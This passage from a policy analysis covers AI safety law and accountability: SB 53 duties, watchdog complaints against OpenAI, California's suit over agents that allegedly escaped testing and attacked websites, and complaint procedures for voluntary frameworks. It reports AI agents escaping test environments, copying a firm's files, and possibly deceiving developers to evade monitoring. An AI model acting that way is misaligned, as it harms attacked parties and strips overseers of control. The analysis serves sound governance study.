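- *Model reports.* When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of the risk assessments it carried out under the framework, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part.
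- *Internal use.* It must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risk from internal use, every three months unless it sets another reasonable schedule.
- *Incidents.* It must report a critical safety incident to that office within 15 days of discovering it. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority.
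- *Honesty.* It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with the framework. Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt.

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. The incident has to involve a model that helps make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

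SB 53 lets each company set its own safety thresholds and safeguards, so a company with a lax framework can comply by following it. A company can also weaken its framework if it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days. This requirement would have partly answered Rost's complaint about Anthropic's May 2025 revision. But the justification can come after the change, and the act does not assign anyone to judge whether it is good.

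Companies may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as they safely can and keep the unredacted original for five years, so an investigator could later check whether a company had claimed "trade secrets" to hide an embarrassing result.

A large developer that breaks its own framework, or most of the act's other rules, faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the state attorney general can sue for it. The sum is trivial for the leading developers, so a public finding that a company broke its safety rules would probably hurt it more than the penalty. The act doesn't mention court orders requiring a company to change its practices.

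Whistleblowers have stronger rights under SB 53. It protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue without waiting for the attorney general. If the employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Other staff have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

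Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous complaints, send each person who complains a monthly update, and report to officers and directors every quarter. Anthropic's voluntary channel already included quarterly reports. The monthly update is a useful addition because an employee who hears nothing for two months knows that the company is breaking the law.

People outside the company get much less. Anyone can report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services, but the office must review only developers' reports and "may" review the rest. The definition of an incident is also narrow. The AI agent's copying of the accounting firm's files would probably not qualify, because nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. It might qualify if the agent had deceived its developer to get around the monitoring in a way that showed a materially higher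 catastrophic risk. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, but the office must publish anonymised totals every year, starting in 2027.

SB 53 could also give nonbinding federal guidance some legal force. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least as strict as California's. A developer can then follow that document instead, but if it does, failing to meet its standards violates state law.

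### The missing risk tiers

The Midas Project, a watchdog, has accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 more than once. The earlier accusation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had rated a high cybersecurity risk. Midas said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required at that risk level. OpenAI replied that Midas had misread the framework but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous", as Fortune (2026) reported in February.

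In May OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal duties. It covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. OpenAI describes three tiers of increasing danger for each risk except harmful manipulation, where it calls its approach "exploratory". For loss of control, a tier 1 model deceives people only in narrow situations where someone has heavily prompted it to. A tier 2 model can reliably avoid detection in many kinds of test. At tier 3, monitoring can't reliably detect or rule out that the model is evading human control.

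Midas's new accusation, made in September, was that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, and had published a system card (its version of a model card) for each. None of the cards mentioned the tiers or had a section matching any of the four risk categories. OpenAI had instead rated the models under its Preparedness Framework, which according to Midas does not assess loss of control.

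Tyler Johnston, who founded Midas, told Fortune that companies have to follow their own rules, though it is "totally up to them to choose what the rules are". OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53 and pointed to its system cards and frameworks. It also said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, and that the newer document explains how its practices fit particular legal requirements.

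Midas's case is weaker than it first looks on the missing tiers and stronger on loss of control. OpenAI's wording is looser than Forlini's description of the framework as a commitment to assign every new model a tier in each of the four categories. OpenAI wrote that it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and that it publishes "details" of its assessments when a model launches. It did not expressly promise to publish a tier, and it had none to publish for manipulation. The missing cyber tier also makes little practical difference, because OpenAI rated Astra "critical" for cyber risk under the Preparedness Framework. That rating means the model can carry out advanced cyberattacks on its own, which is very similar to OpenAI's description of tier 3.

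On loss of control, however, OpenAI wrote that it currently estimates how severe and how likely the harm would be. If it did this for Astra under the framework, SB 53 required OpenAI to publish a summary of the assessment and its result by the day of release. If it didn't, it appears to have departed from its own framework. OpenAI could answer that the relevant tests are in the system card under another name, since the act doesn't prescribe headings. It would then have to identify those tests and show what it concluded from them. It could also point out that it called most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory, though that is a better excuse for a rough assessment than for not doing one.

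No regulator appears to have ruled on Midas's accusation by early December. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena on September 30, but it was part of an inquiry into incidents involving the company's models. His office's announcement, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), adds that the office was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law. Bonta has no duty to tell Midas whether he agrees with it. If he sued and a court counted one violation for each release, the maximum penalty would be $3 million.

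### Models below the threshold

All of this assumes that the models are large enough for SB 53 to cover them. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, cast doubt on that assumption for much of the industry. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, he wrote that Anthropic had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. He argued that better algorithms have contributed the most to recent gains in capability.

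The threshold includes computation used after the first training run. Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model and another 4 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards for good answers. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, so the act applies. If more efficient methods cut both figures by a third, the total falls to about 7 × 10²⁵ and the act no longer applies, even though the model is just as capable and dangerous.

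Under SB 53, a company that has ever trained a model above the threshold remains a frontier developer. But its framework has to cover only its frontier models, and it has to publish the required report only when it releases one. For smaller models, the act encourages but does not require companies to report incidents. The whistleblower rules, however, cover dangers from any foundation model, the act's term for a broad, general-purpose model of any size, so an Anthropic safety researcher could report a danger from a model below the threshold and still be protected.

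Anthropic may well publish the same safety information about its smaller models anyway, and it has strong reasons to. But the attorney general could not seek a penalty under SB 53 if it stopped.

Outsiders also can't easily tell which models the act covers. Kaplan wrote that public estimates of the computing used to train Claude models have typically been too high. A watchdog could therefore spend months building a case about a model that turns out to be exempt. The same could happen with GPT-5.6, since the *Frontier Governance Framework* uses SB 53's definition of a frontier model. OpenAI told Fortune that it complied with the act, which is a different defence from saying the act doesn't apply.

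The legislature anticipated that the definition might go out of date, so it required California's Department of Technology to recommend, by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, whether to change it. The department has to consider whether companies can tell in advance that the act will cover them and whether outsiders can verify that it does. A company can estimate computing power before training starts, but that figure is hard for outsiders to verify. A test based on capability would track the danger more closely, though nobody could apply it until the model existed.

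A sensible compromise would be to keep the computing threshold and also cover any model that a large developer presents as its most capable. Outsiders could identify these models from the company's own announcements. A company might respond by advertising its models more modestly, but that would make it harder to compete for customers. The department can only recommend this change, and the legislature would have to pass it.

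### When a voluntary statement becomes unlawful

Deception law applies to a company no matter how much computing power it uses. The main federal rule is section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits deceptive practices in commerce. A practice is generally deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that would affect the consumer's choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

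A company's legal risk depends on how it words its statements. "We care deeply about safety" is too vague to be false. "We monitor our agents at all times" describes a current practice and is false if the monitoring has known gaps. "We will publish a safety report with every model" is a promise about the future. The FTC has often treated broken promises in privacy policies as deceptive, and could apply the same theory to broken safety promises. That theory would be much harder to use against Anthropic, which openly withdrew its general promise to pause, than against a developer that left a similar promise on its website and ignored it.

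SB 53 is stricter than deception law in one respect, because a large developer that fails to follow its framework violates the act even if nobody read the framework. But deception law covers more kinds of statements, including blog posts, interviews and voluntary policies such as the Preparedness Framework.

On September 30, 2026, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over the risks their technology might pose to consumers, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. It had opened the inquiry that summer. The FTC can compel companies to hand over documents through civil investigative demands, which work much like subpoenas. Outside critics cannot, and without internal records it is hard to show that a company's statements about its monitoring were false.

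The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It can obtain an order, often by settlement, and then seek penalties if the company violates it. A settlement could therefore turn a voluntary promise, such as testing agents only in isolated environments, into a legal duty that the company can't drop on its own. As of early December, the FTC did not appear to have brought a case from the inquiry, and its broad interest in consumer risk doesn't show that it is focusing on safety promises.

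### California's suit against OpenAI

California sued first, on November 16, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the company it oversees. In the complaint, the Attorney General of California calls several kinds of public assurance misleading:

| What OpenAI told the public, according to the state | What the state alleges |
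|---|---|
| It used appropriate safeguards throughout development | It deliberately left out or removed safeguards while training and experimenting with models |
| It robustly monitored its models | It learned of the attack from Hugging Face, days later |
| Its test environments were secure enough to stop models breaking out | The environment was flawed and exploitable, and OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing |
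| It kept experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight | In the weeks before the attack, it ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped |

The state also accuses OpenAI of failing to follow its internal policies, including the Preparedness Framework, which called for continuous and robust monitoring. This account comes from Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the complaint.

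California makes claims under its unfair competition law, which covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, including statements likely to deceive the public, and its public nuisance law, which covers conduct that endangers the community at large. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office summed up its case by saying the company had "misled and endangered the public".

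The nuisance claim matters because it doesn't depend on anything OpenAI said. If a court decided that the company's assurances were too general to mislead anyone, the state could still argue that running dangerous models in a weak test environment threatened every computer connected to the internet. The claim also fits the victims better, because a business attacked by an AI agent may never have read OpenAI's safety policies or bought anything from the company.

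The complaint's heading cites these two laws and not SB 53, possibly because the older laws offer more remedies. California wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, end the alleged nuisance and give up profits from the conduct, while SB 53 mentions only penalties. The lasting effect of an order could be important because OpenAI paused training of its most capable models on September 25 and ended the pause six days later, according to Headwaters Wire.

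The state also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted only the 80 or so times OpenAI lost control of its agents, the total would be about $200,000 per defendant. The total could be far larger if the court counted every person who saw a misleading statement. A court order on how OpenAI tests models is probably a greater concern for the company than the penalties.

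OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that since the attack the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address misaligned behaviour. He said the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying when agents depart from instructions. OpenAI also promised to keep working with the attorney general's office on safety standards for the whole industry.

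These steps may persuade a judge that a broad order is unnecessary, but they all came after the statements that California calls misleading. A better defence to the deception claim would be that OpenAI did have monitoring and isolated test environments, and that they failed. Saying that safeguards are in place is not a lie just because they later fail. But OpenAI allegedly had warning signs for weeks, and this defence won't help if its staff knew that agents were getting out while the company was still assuring the public of constant oversight. A court will also need the exact words of each statement, because "robust monitoring" is easier to defend than "constant oversight".

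The state also says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. If so, even a state with subpoena power has struggled to learn what happened. It still learned more than an outside critic could, because OpenAI made its admission about the 80 incidents to the attorney general's office. A court can also order the company to produce documents as the case goes on.

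Other states are using similar laws. PPC Land (2026) reported that Florida's June suit combines deceptive trade practices with negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance, and personally names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Florida seeks up to $10,000 per violation, four times California's figure. Boone counts at least eight states that sued OpenAI over harm from its chatbot before California sued. Those cases concern a product that people use, so the states can point to customers who relied on what OpenAI told them, whereas California has to show why the public would care about the conditions in which a company tests unreleased models. That should be easier after the July attack than it would have been a year earlier.

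California's attorney general also used leverage over OpenAI without going to trial, investigating its proposed restructuring for a year and a half and negotiating concessions. The concessions included an assurance that "safety will be prioritized", according to the office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). Such leverage is rare, because few AI companies need an attorney general's cooperation to reorganise. The office's public wording is also too vague to judge whether OpenAI kept its word, and a year later the same office accused the company of putting growth ahead of safety.

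### The European code

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. They can show that they comply by following the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. A company that rejects the code has to prove its compliance some other way.

OpenAI uses the *Frontier Governance Framework* as the framework that SB 53 requires in California and as a public summary, for Europe, of a fuller safety and security framework. OpenAI also accepts some duties only for Europe. It will revise its report on a model if it has reason to think that its case for accepting the risks no longer holds, and it will draw up a plan to fix the problem if it finds that it isn't following the code.

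The European system is stronger than SB 53 in two ways. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations carries systemic risk, a tenth of California's threshold, and the European Commission can designate smaller models too. Many of the models Kaplan described may therefore fall under European rules but not California's. The Commission can also assess whether a developer's measures are good enough, while California's attorney general can penalise OpenAI under SB 53 for breaking its framework but not for writing a weak one. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

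### Whether companies will promise less

A law that punishes companies for breaking their promises gives them a reason to promise less. For example, one developer might commit in its framework to test every model for loss of control and publish the result before release, while another with the same safety practices writes only that it may conduct such tests where appropriate. If both skip the test on one model, SB 53 exposes only the first developer to a penalty.

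OpenAI's conduct in 2026 offers some evidence of this. In February Midas judged the company against its Preparedness Framework. Three months later OpenAI put its legal commitments into a separate document "designed to meet the baseline legal requirements". OpenAI wrote in the announcement that the Preparedness Framework also covers "internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements". The new document uses cautious language in places where OpenAI could have made a firmer commitment. For example, SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it approaches third-party assessment, and OpenAI wrote that it "may" seek advice from outside experts, which probably satisfies the act but commits the company to very little.

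Because of this separation, if OpenAI departs from the Preparedness Framework, it can argue that SB 53 requires it to follow a different framework. The act would then leave the most ambitious parts of OpenAI's safety policy unenforced.

A more innocent explanation is that a company with legal duties in California and Europe would reasonably want one document for both, and might not want to rewrite its technical policy every time a legal definition changed. The new framework also has tiers for loss of control, a commitment that the Preparedness Framework lacked, if Midas is right. OpenAI very likely added them because the law counts a model's escape from its developer as a catastrophic risk, so the legal requirement seems to have produced a new promise, although a hedged one.

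Silence also has limited benefits for companies. A large developer must publish a framework that covers all ten topics. Its strongest promises can have legal consequences even if it keeps them in a voluntary document, as California's use of the Preparedness Framework shows. Nuisance and negligence claims can succeed against a company that promised nothing. Customers, recruits and governments also expect assurances, so saying nothing about safety would hurt a developer's standing with them.

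Companies are therefore more likely to make their commitments vaguer than to stop publishing them. That would still make it harder for outsiders to hold them to account. But OpenAI is only one company, and SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, so it is too early to say how common this response will be.

California could reduce the problem by requiring a minimum level of detail. The act requires a framework to describe the company's thresholds. It could also require each threshold to be clear enough for an outside expert to tell whether a model has crossed it, and require the company to publish the answer for every new model. The careful company in the example would then have no reason to copy the vague one.

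The attorney general could announce, without new legislation, that small breaches a company reports and corrects itself will bring little or no penalty. The act already ties the penalty to the severity of the violation. Anthropic once disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days late. A company that fears a $1 million claim over such a delay will probably stop setting itself deadlines.

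## Complaint procedures for standards that no court enforces

The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of ignoring its own framework, but nobody had to rule on the accusation. Most voluntary AI standards have the same gap, judging by the 634 soft-law programs in the database that Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant built at Arizona State University.

### What the soft-law database shows

According to its article *Soft law 2.0*, the Arizona State team recorded 14 facts about each program, such as its type and country of origin, and labelled the text by theme. Gutierrez told the Carnegie Council (2021) that the search focused mainly on programs in English, so the database probably undercounts programs from non-English-speaking countries.

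About 197 of the programs covered in *Regulating Machine Learning* (Marchant, 2023) disclosed some means of implementation or enforcement, going by the share it reports, but the number that could handle a complaint must be much smaller. The paper's count includes staff training, a dedicated budget and support from senior executives, none of which gives an outsider anywhere to complain. It also includes outside verification and external committees, which come closer to doing so. In addition, 79% of the programs were principles, recommendations or strategies, which are often too general for anyone to show a breach. Only 16 were certification schemes or similar voluntary programs.

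The data end in 2019, before any developer had published a frontier safety framework. They show the habits companies and governments had formed by then, and the 2023 White House pledges followed the same pattern.

Gutierrez and Marchant want the people who write soft law to build in incentives and enforcement from the start, an approach they call "Soft Law 2.0". Gutierrez described three situations in which earlier programs worked. In the first, companies expected binding rules if they did not comply. In the second, an industry wanted to prevent legislation, as when video game publishers set up their own rating board to avoid labels designed by Congress. In the third, complying benefited companies directly, such as by improving their reputation or protecting them from lawsuits.

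*“Soft Law” Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Marchant, 2019) suggests that insurers could put pressure on developers by refusing to cover those that ignore a code of conduct, funders by withholding grants, and business partners by insisting on certification. It also lists the FTC's power over deceptive promises. In *Private Standards as Liability Shields*, Marchant and Jordan Buckwald later propose that states use private AI standards to protect companies from liability.

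These ideas are sensible, but most of them give power to organisations that already deal with the company. An insurer can stop covering a developer, but it has no reason to respond to an outsider who thinks the developer skipped a test. A few bodies outside AI take complaints from people with no contract to enforce, and their records show what such a procedure can achieve.

### The OECD's National Contact Points

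The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, publishes guidelines for multinational companies on subjects such as human rights, disclosure and consumer protection. Companies have no legal duty to follow them. But each of the 52 governments taking part must run a National Contact Point, an office that hears complaints about companies operating in or from its country. A person or organisation from anywhere in the world can file one. The OECD's *National Contact Points for Responsible Business Conduct* (2026) describes five steps:

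1. *Coordination.* If the complaint concerns several countries, their contact points agree on which will lead.
2. *Initial assessment.* The lead office decides whether the complaint deserves further examination.
3. *Good offices.* If so, it offers to help the two sides reach an agreement, usually through mediation.
4. *Conclusion.* It publishes a final statement, which may recommend changes or rule on whether the company followed the guidelines.
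5. *Follow-up.* It checks later what the company did.

A complaint about Uber went through most of these steps. In April 2021 an international alliance of app-based drivers complained to the Dutch contact point about pay, safety and the way Uber blocked drivers from its platform. The two sides could not agree on terms for mediation, so the contact point examined the complaint. In May 2025 it found that Uber had not done enough to check whether drivers earned a living wage, that its process for blocking drivers lacked transparency and a proper way to appeal, and that it had not involved drivers enough in decisions about their work. In its finding on blocking, the contact point took account of the risks of letting algorithms make those decisions.

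The drivers got a reasoned public finding against a large technology company without going to court, but it took them four years. The average case that ended in 2025 had lasted about 29 months, compared with a target of 12 to 14 months. A frontier developer would probably have replaced the model in dispute several times by then.

The contact points closed 56 cases in 2025:

| Result | Cases |
|---|---|
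| Office declined the complaint at the initial assessment | 26 |
| The two sides reached an agreement | 7 |
| No agreement, and the office ruled that the company had not followed the guidelines | 7 |
| No agreement and no ruling | 16 |

Of the cases that ended without agreement, about 39% did so mainly because the company declined mediation. The offices made recommendations in nearly all of those cases but often did not check what happened next. They had planned to follow up on 16 of the cases that ended in 2024 but reported on only six in 2025. Two companies had carried out the recommendations in full and two had carried out none. In the other two cases, the office recorded both sides' views without drawing a conclusion.

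In its *Annual analysis of community and NGO-led National Contact Point complaints* (2026), OECD Watch concludes that voluntary standards alone do not make companies act responsibly, and calls for binding regulation. OECD Watch works with the groups that bring these complaints, so its frustration is unsurprising. The follow-up figures are consistent with its conclusion, but there are too few of them to show how often companies comply.

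A complaint about AI could now rest on a more specific standard. In 2026 the OECD released guidance on how companies that develop or use AI should manage its risks. The Australian contact point (AusNCP) calls it the most comprehensive available on its page *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026). In *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, OECD Watch welcomes the guidance's emphasis on consulting the people AI affects, but faults it for giving too few examples of the harms.

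The outcome of a complaint would depend heavily on which country handles it. The contact point in the country where a company has its headquarters usually leads, and most frontier developers are American. The US office, in the State Department, has traditionally declined to rule on whether a company broke the guidelines. A complaint about OpenAI might therefore end with an offer of mediation that the company could refuse. Google DeepMind is based in London, and the British office does make rulings. In 2022 it found that Bonsucro, a body that certifies sugar producers, had readmitted a member without properly checking allegations of human rights abuses in Cambodia.

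### The World Bank Inspection Panel

The World Bank lends to governments for projects such as roads and dams, and has its own rules on matters such as resettling people displaced by them. Its legal immunities make it hard to sue. In 1993, after a long controversy over a dam in India, its board created the Inspection Panel, whose three members investigate whether the Bank followed its rules. Of the three bodies, the Panel is the closest to what a company framework would need, because it holds the Bank to policies the Bank wrote for itself.

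Two or more people who say a project has harmed them, or is likely to, can complain to the World Bank's Inspection Panel if they have already raised the problem with Bank staff. Management then has 21 working days to respond, and the Panel takes about as long to decide whether to recommend an investigation, which the board must approve. Since 2020, the complainants and the borrowing government have also been able to try mediation at this point. If the Panel investigates, it reports to the board, management proposes a plan to fix the problems, and the board decides what to do.

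In Uganda, people living along a road that the World Bank was paying to upgrade complained that construction workers had sexually exploited girls. The Bank cancelled its funding in December 2015, while the complaint was still open. In 2016, its Inspection Panel reported that the Bank had not followed its own rules and had supervised the project poorly. The Bank paid for support for the victims, and the complaint led it to set up a task force on sexual violence linked to its projects.

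The Panel received roughly 130 complaints in its first 25 years and fully investigated about a quarter of them. Some of the rest were outside its remit, and others ended when management offered a solution early, so the low investigation rate doesn't necessarily mean the Panel ignored people.

To protect the Inspection Panel's independence, the World Bank limits members to a single five-year term and bars them from ever working for the Bank again. METR's staff and accounting firms' partners face no rules this strict when they evaluate an AI developer.

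The Panel's harm requirement would not work well for AI safety. Villagers can show that a planned road will take their land, but someone worried that a model might evade human control usually can't show that it is likely to hurt them in particular. If they could, it might be too late to complain.

### The National Advertising Division

The US advertising industry created the National Advertising Division (NAD) in 1971 to check whether national advertisements are truthful. Most of its cases begin when a company challenges a rival's advertisement. Consumers can complain too, and NAD opens some cases itself.

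A company that files a standard challenge to a competitor's advertising with the National Advertising Division (NAD) pays a fee that can reach tens of thousands of dollars. The advertiser then has 15 working days to send evidence for its claims, and each side can respond once more. NAD's lawyers decide the case and publish a summary. The advertiser must state whether it will comply, and it can appeal to a panel drawn mostly from the industry. If the advertiser refuses to take part or to comply, NAD can refer the case to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which does not have to act.

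NAD has long reported that more than 90% of advertisers comply, a far better record than that of the contact points. The threat of an FTC investigation probably explains part of the difference. NAD also asks for less, since changing a slogan is cheap compared with paying thousands of drivers a living wage. And an advertiser that relies on NAD to restrain its competitors has a reason to respect NAD's decisions.

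In April 2025, NAD published a decision on Apple's claim that Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features for its phones and computers, was "available now". NAD found that some of the features were not ready when the iPhone 16 went on sale, and that Apple had not made this clear enough. It recommended that Apple change or drop the claim. Apple disagreed with part of the decision but agreed to follow it.

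The burden of proof is the most useful feature of this procedure. A challenger at NAD only has to raise a reasonable question, and the advertiser must then produce the evidence, because it made the claim and has the data. Midas, by contrast, had to try to show from public documents that OpenAI had not done something.

### Complaints about AI developers so far

The Apple case was about which features customers could use, and NAD opened it through its own monitoring. A few weeks later, NAD also asked Microsoft to change or drop a claim about how much its Copilot assistant raised productivity. Neither case dealt with severe risks. A rival could probably challenge an advertisement that called a model the most thoroughly tested on the market, but a safety framework is not an advertisement in the ordinary sense, and NAD might well decline a complaint about one.

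No contact point appears to have received a complaint about the safety of a frontier developer's models. OECD Watch lists complaints against Amazon, which develops AI, but classes them under labour rights. The OECD counted 13 cases in 2025 in the information and communication sector, which includes AI companies. It expects the contact points' role in AI to develop. The Inspection Panel could consider an AI system only if the Bank had financed it.

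The nearest thing to a complaint about voluntary AI standards is one that EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, filed with the FTC in October 2024 (EPIC, 2024). It asked the FTC to investigate OpenAI, partly for failing to meet established public policy standards for responsible AI. The complaint put EPIC's case on record, but the FTC does not have to answer it or explain why it takes no action.

### An industry body modelled on FINRA

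In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed a standards body that might fill the gap. It would resemble the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers. Industry would provide most of the money, the federal government would oversee the body, and its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers.

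The body would set benchmarks to decide which models count as frontier models, and test those models for dangers such as hacking, biological weapons and deception. At first, developers would share each model voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, frontier models would have to pass them before being released in the United States. Hassabis also suggested that the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough.

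Hassabis wanted the body running by the end of 2026, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). A week later, Kahn's *A FINRA for AI?* (2026) reported that support was building. The White House accord in September did not create the body. Anthropic's Dario Amodei preferred a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, able from the first day to block a model's release, according to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026).

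FINRA is a private body, but its power comes from a statute. Congress authorised bodies of this kind in 1938, and federal law requires most firms that sell securities to the public to join one. FINRA can fine its members or bar them from the industry. A broker that resigned to avoid these penalties would have to give up its business.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) also supervises FINRA closely. It must approve most of FINRA's rules, usually after public comment, and a broker that FINRA disciplines can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. In 2024 the D.C. Circuit held in *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* that a firm was likely to succeed in arguing that FINRA could not expel it before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. A private body with power over who may do business therefore seems to need government review for constitutional as well as practical reasons.

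Hassabis's body would begin with none of this. In its voluntary phase, it would have about as much power as the federal center at NIST, which already tests unreleased models by agreement, though it might have far more money. Making the tests compulsory would almost certainly take an act of Congress. Antitrust law is another obstacle, since competitors that agree to delay their products normally risk a lawsuit. *Governing AI Without Agencies*, an article on self-regulation, treats antitrust as the main legal limit on such bodies. Courts have shielded securities regulators from some antitrust claims because the SEC supervises them. A coordinated slowdown would therefore be safest under a statute that gave some agency a similar role.

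Another way to get companies to join is to offer them legal protection. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that government-authorised private bodies certify developers who opt in, and that these developers be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. This might attract more companies than asking them to cooperate. But people hurt by that misuse would lose a way to seek redress, so a certifier ought at least to hear their complaints.

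Hassabis did not describe any way for outsiders to complain. FINRA investigates complaints from investors, and a customer can usually require a broker to go to arbitration. Someone who believed that a developer had hidden a test result from the new body would need at least a way to have the complaint investigated. Otherwise the body might test models well and still never learn that a developer had broken a promise.

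### A procedure for a company framework

A developer could set up a complaint procedure without waiting for Congress or the rest of the industry. The table shows one possible version, which combines features of the three bodies with the reforms to agency guidance.

| Part | How it would work | Closest model |
|---|---|---|
| Numbered commitments | Each promise has a number and states what the company will do, by when and what it will publish | Little precedent in the pledges so far |
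| Reasons for changes | The company publishes the old text, the new text and its reasons. A reviewer judges past conduct by the text in force at the time | California's SB 53, which requires a justification |
| Right to petition | Anyone can allege a breach or ask for a change, without showing personal harm | Petitions to federal agencies |
| Deadline | The company answers within 30 days of the reviewer accepting a complaint | The Inspection Panel's limit on management |
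| Independent reviewer | A reviewer with a single fixed term, who can't take a job with the company afterward, sees the internal records | The Inspection Panel |
| Public finding | The reviewer publishes a decision within another 60 days. The company has 15 days to say what it will do, and the reviewer checks six months later | NAD and the contact points |

If a complaint alleged that a company broke a promise, the company would have to show that it had kept the promise, much as an advertiser has to support its claims before the National Advertising Division (NAD). If a researcher instead petitioned to change a promise, for example by arguing that a danger threshold was too high, the reviewer would check only whether the company's answer addressed the argument and would leave the choice of threshold to the company. Otherwise the reviewer would gradually end up writing the framework.

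### A complaint about a missing risk rating

Suppose commitment 12 in a developer's framework reads, "Before releasing a new frontier model, we will rate its risk of escaping human control as low, medium or high, and publish the rating with our main evidence." On March 1 the company releases a model. Its safety report rates the model's hacking and biological risks but not its risk of loss of control. Midas alleged the same omission in OpenAI's case.

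On March 8 a watchdog files a one-page complaint that cites commitment 12 and links to the report. The reviewer accepts it by March 22, because it names a specific promise and the omission is visible to anyone. The company has until April 21 to answer, and what happens next depends on what it says:

- *It rated the model but left the rating out of the report.* The reviewer checks the date on the internal record. If the company made the rating before release, it broke only the promise to publish, and it can repair the breach in a day.
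- *It ran relevant tests but never turned them into a rating.* The reviewer finds a breach, and recommends that the company produce the rating and say whether it would have changed the decision to release.
- *It did not test for loss of control.* This is the most serious answer. The reviewer could recommend that the company run the tests immediately and limit the model's riskiest uses until it has the results.
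- *It says that the model was a minor update, so commitment 12 did not apply.* The reviewer decides what an ordinary reader would have taken "new frontier model" to mean. The company can clarify the wording for its next release but not for this one.

The reviewer publishes a finding by June 20, and by July 5 the company says what it will do. The process takes about four months, far less than the contact points' average but still slow for a model that people have been using since March. Whether a rating is missing is a simple question, so the reviewer should resolve it faster. NAD has an expedited track that aims to settle single, straightforward issues within 20 working days. With a similar track, the watchdog could have an answer by early April, and the reviewer could keep the longer timetable for disputes about the quality of the tests.

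The watchdog would learn something even if it lost its complaint. If the rating had existed all along, the public would get to see it. OpenAI's reply to Midas settled much less than a complaint procedure would.

### Capture

A reviewer that depends on a company's money or goodwill may go easy on it. The Inspection Panel's employment rules would help, and so would paying reviewers from a common fund that all the developers support. NAD suggests that an industry can run a fairly credible process for itself, but in advertising disputes the industry has interests on both sides, since the challenger wants the claim withdrawn and the advertiser wants to keep it. AI developers, however, might all prefer a lenient reading of a promise about loss of control, because each could be the next to face a complaint.

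The reviewer should therefore take complaints from people outside the industry, free of charge. Rules on who appoints the reviewer would also help. A reviewer appointed by Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, for example, could be more credible than one appointed by the executives whose decisions are under review.

Some critics would reject the arrangement even with an honest reviewer, because the company still decides what to promise. *Regulatory Markets*, by Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, points out that modern societies settle such trade-offs through law and politics, which ultimately answer to citizens. A complaint procedure cannot provide that accountability. It can make a company keep a promise about loss of control, but it cannot decide how much of that risk the public should bear.

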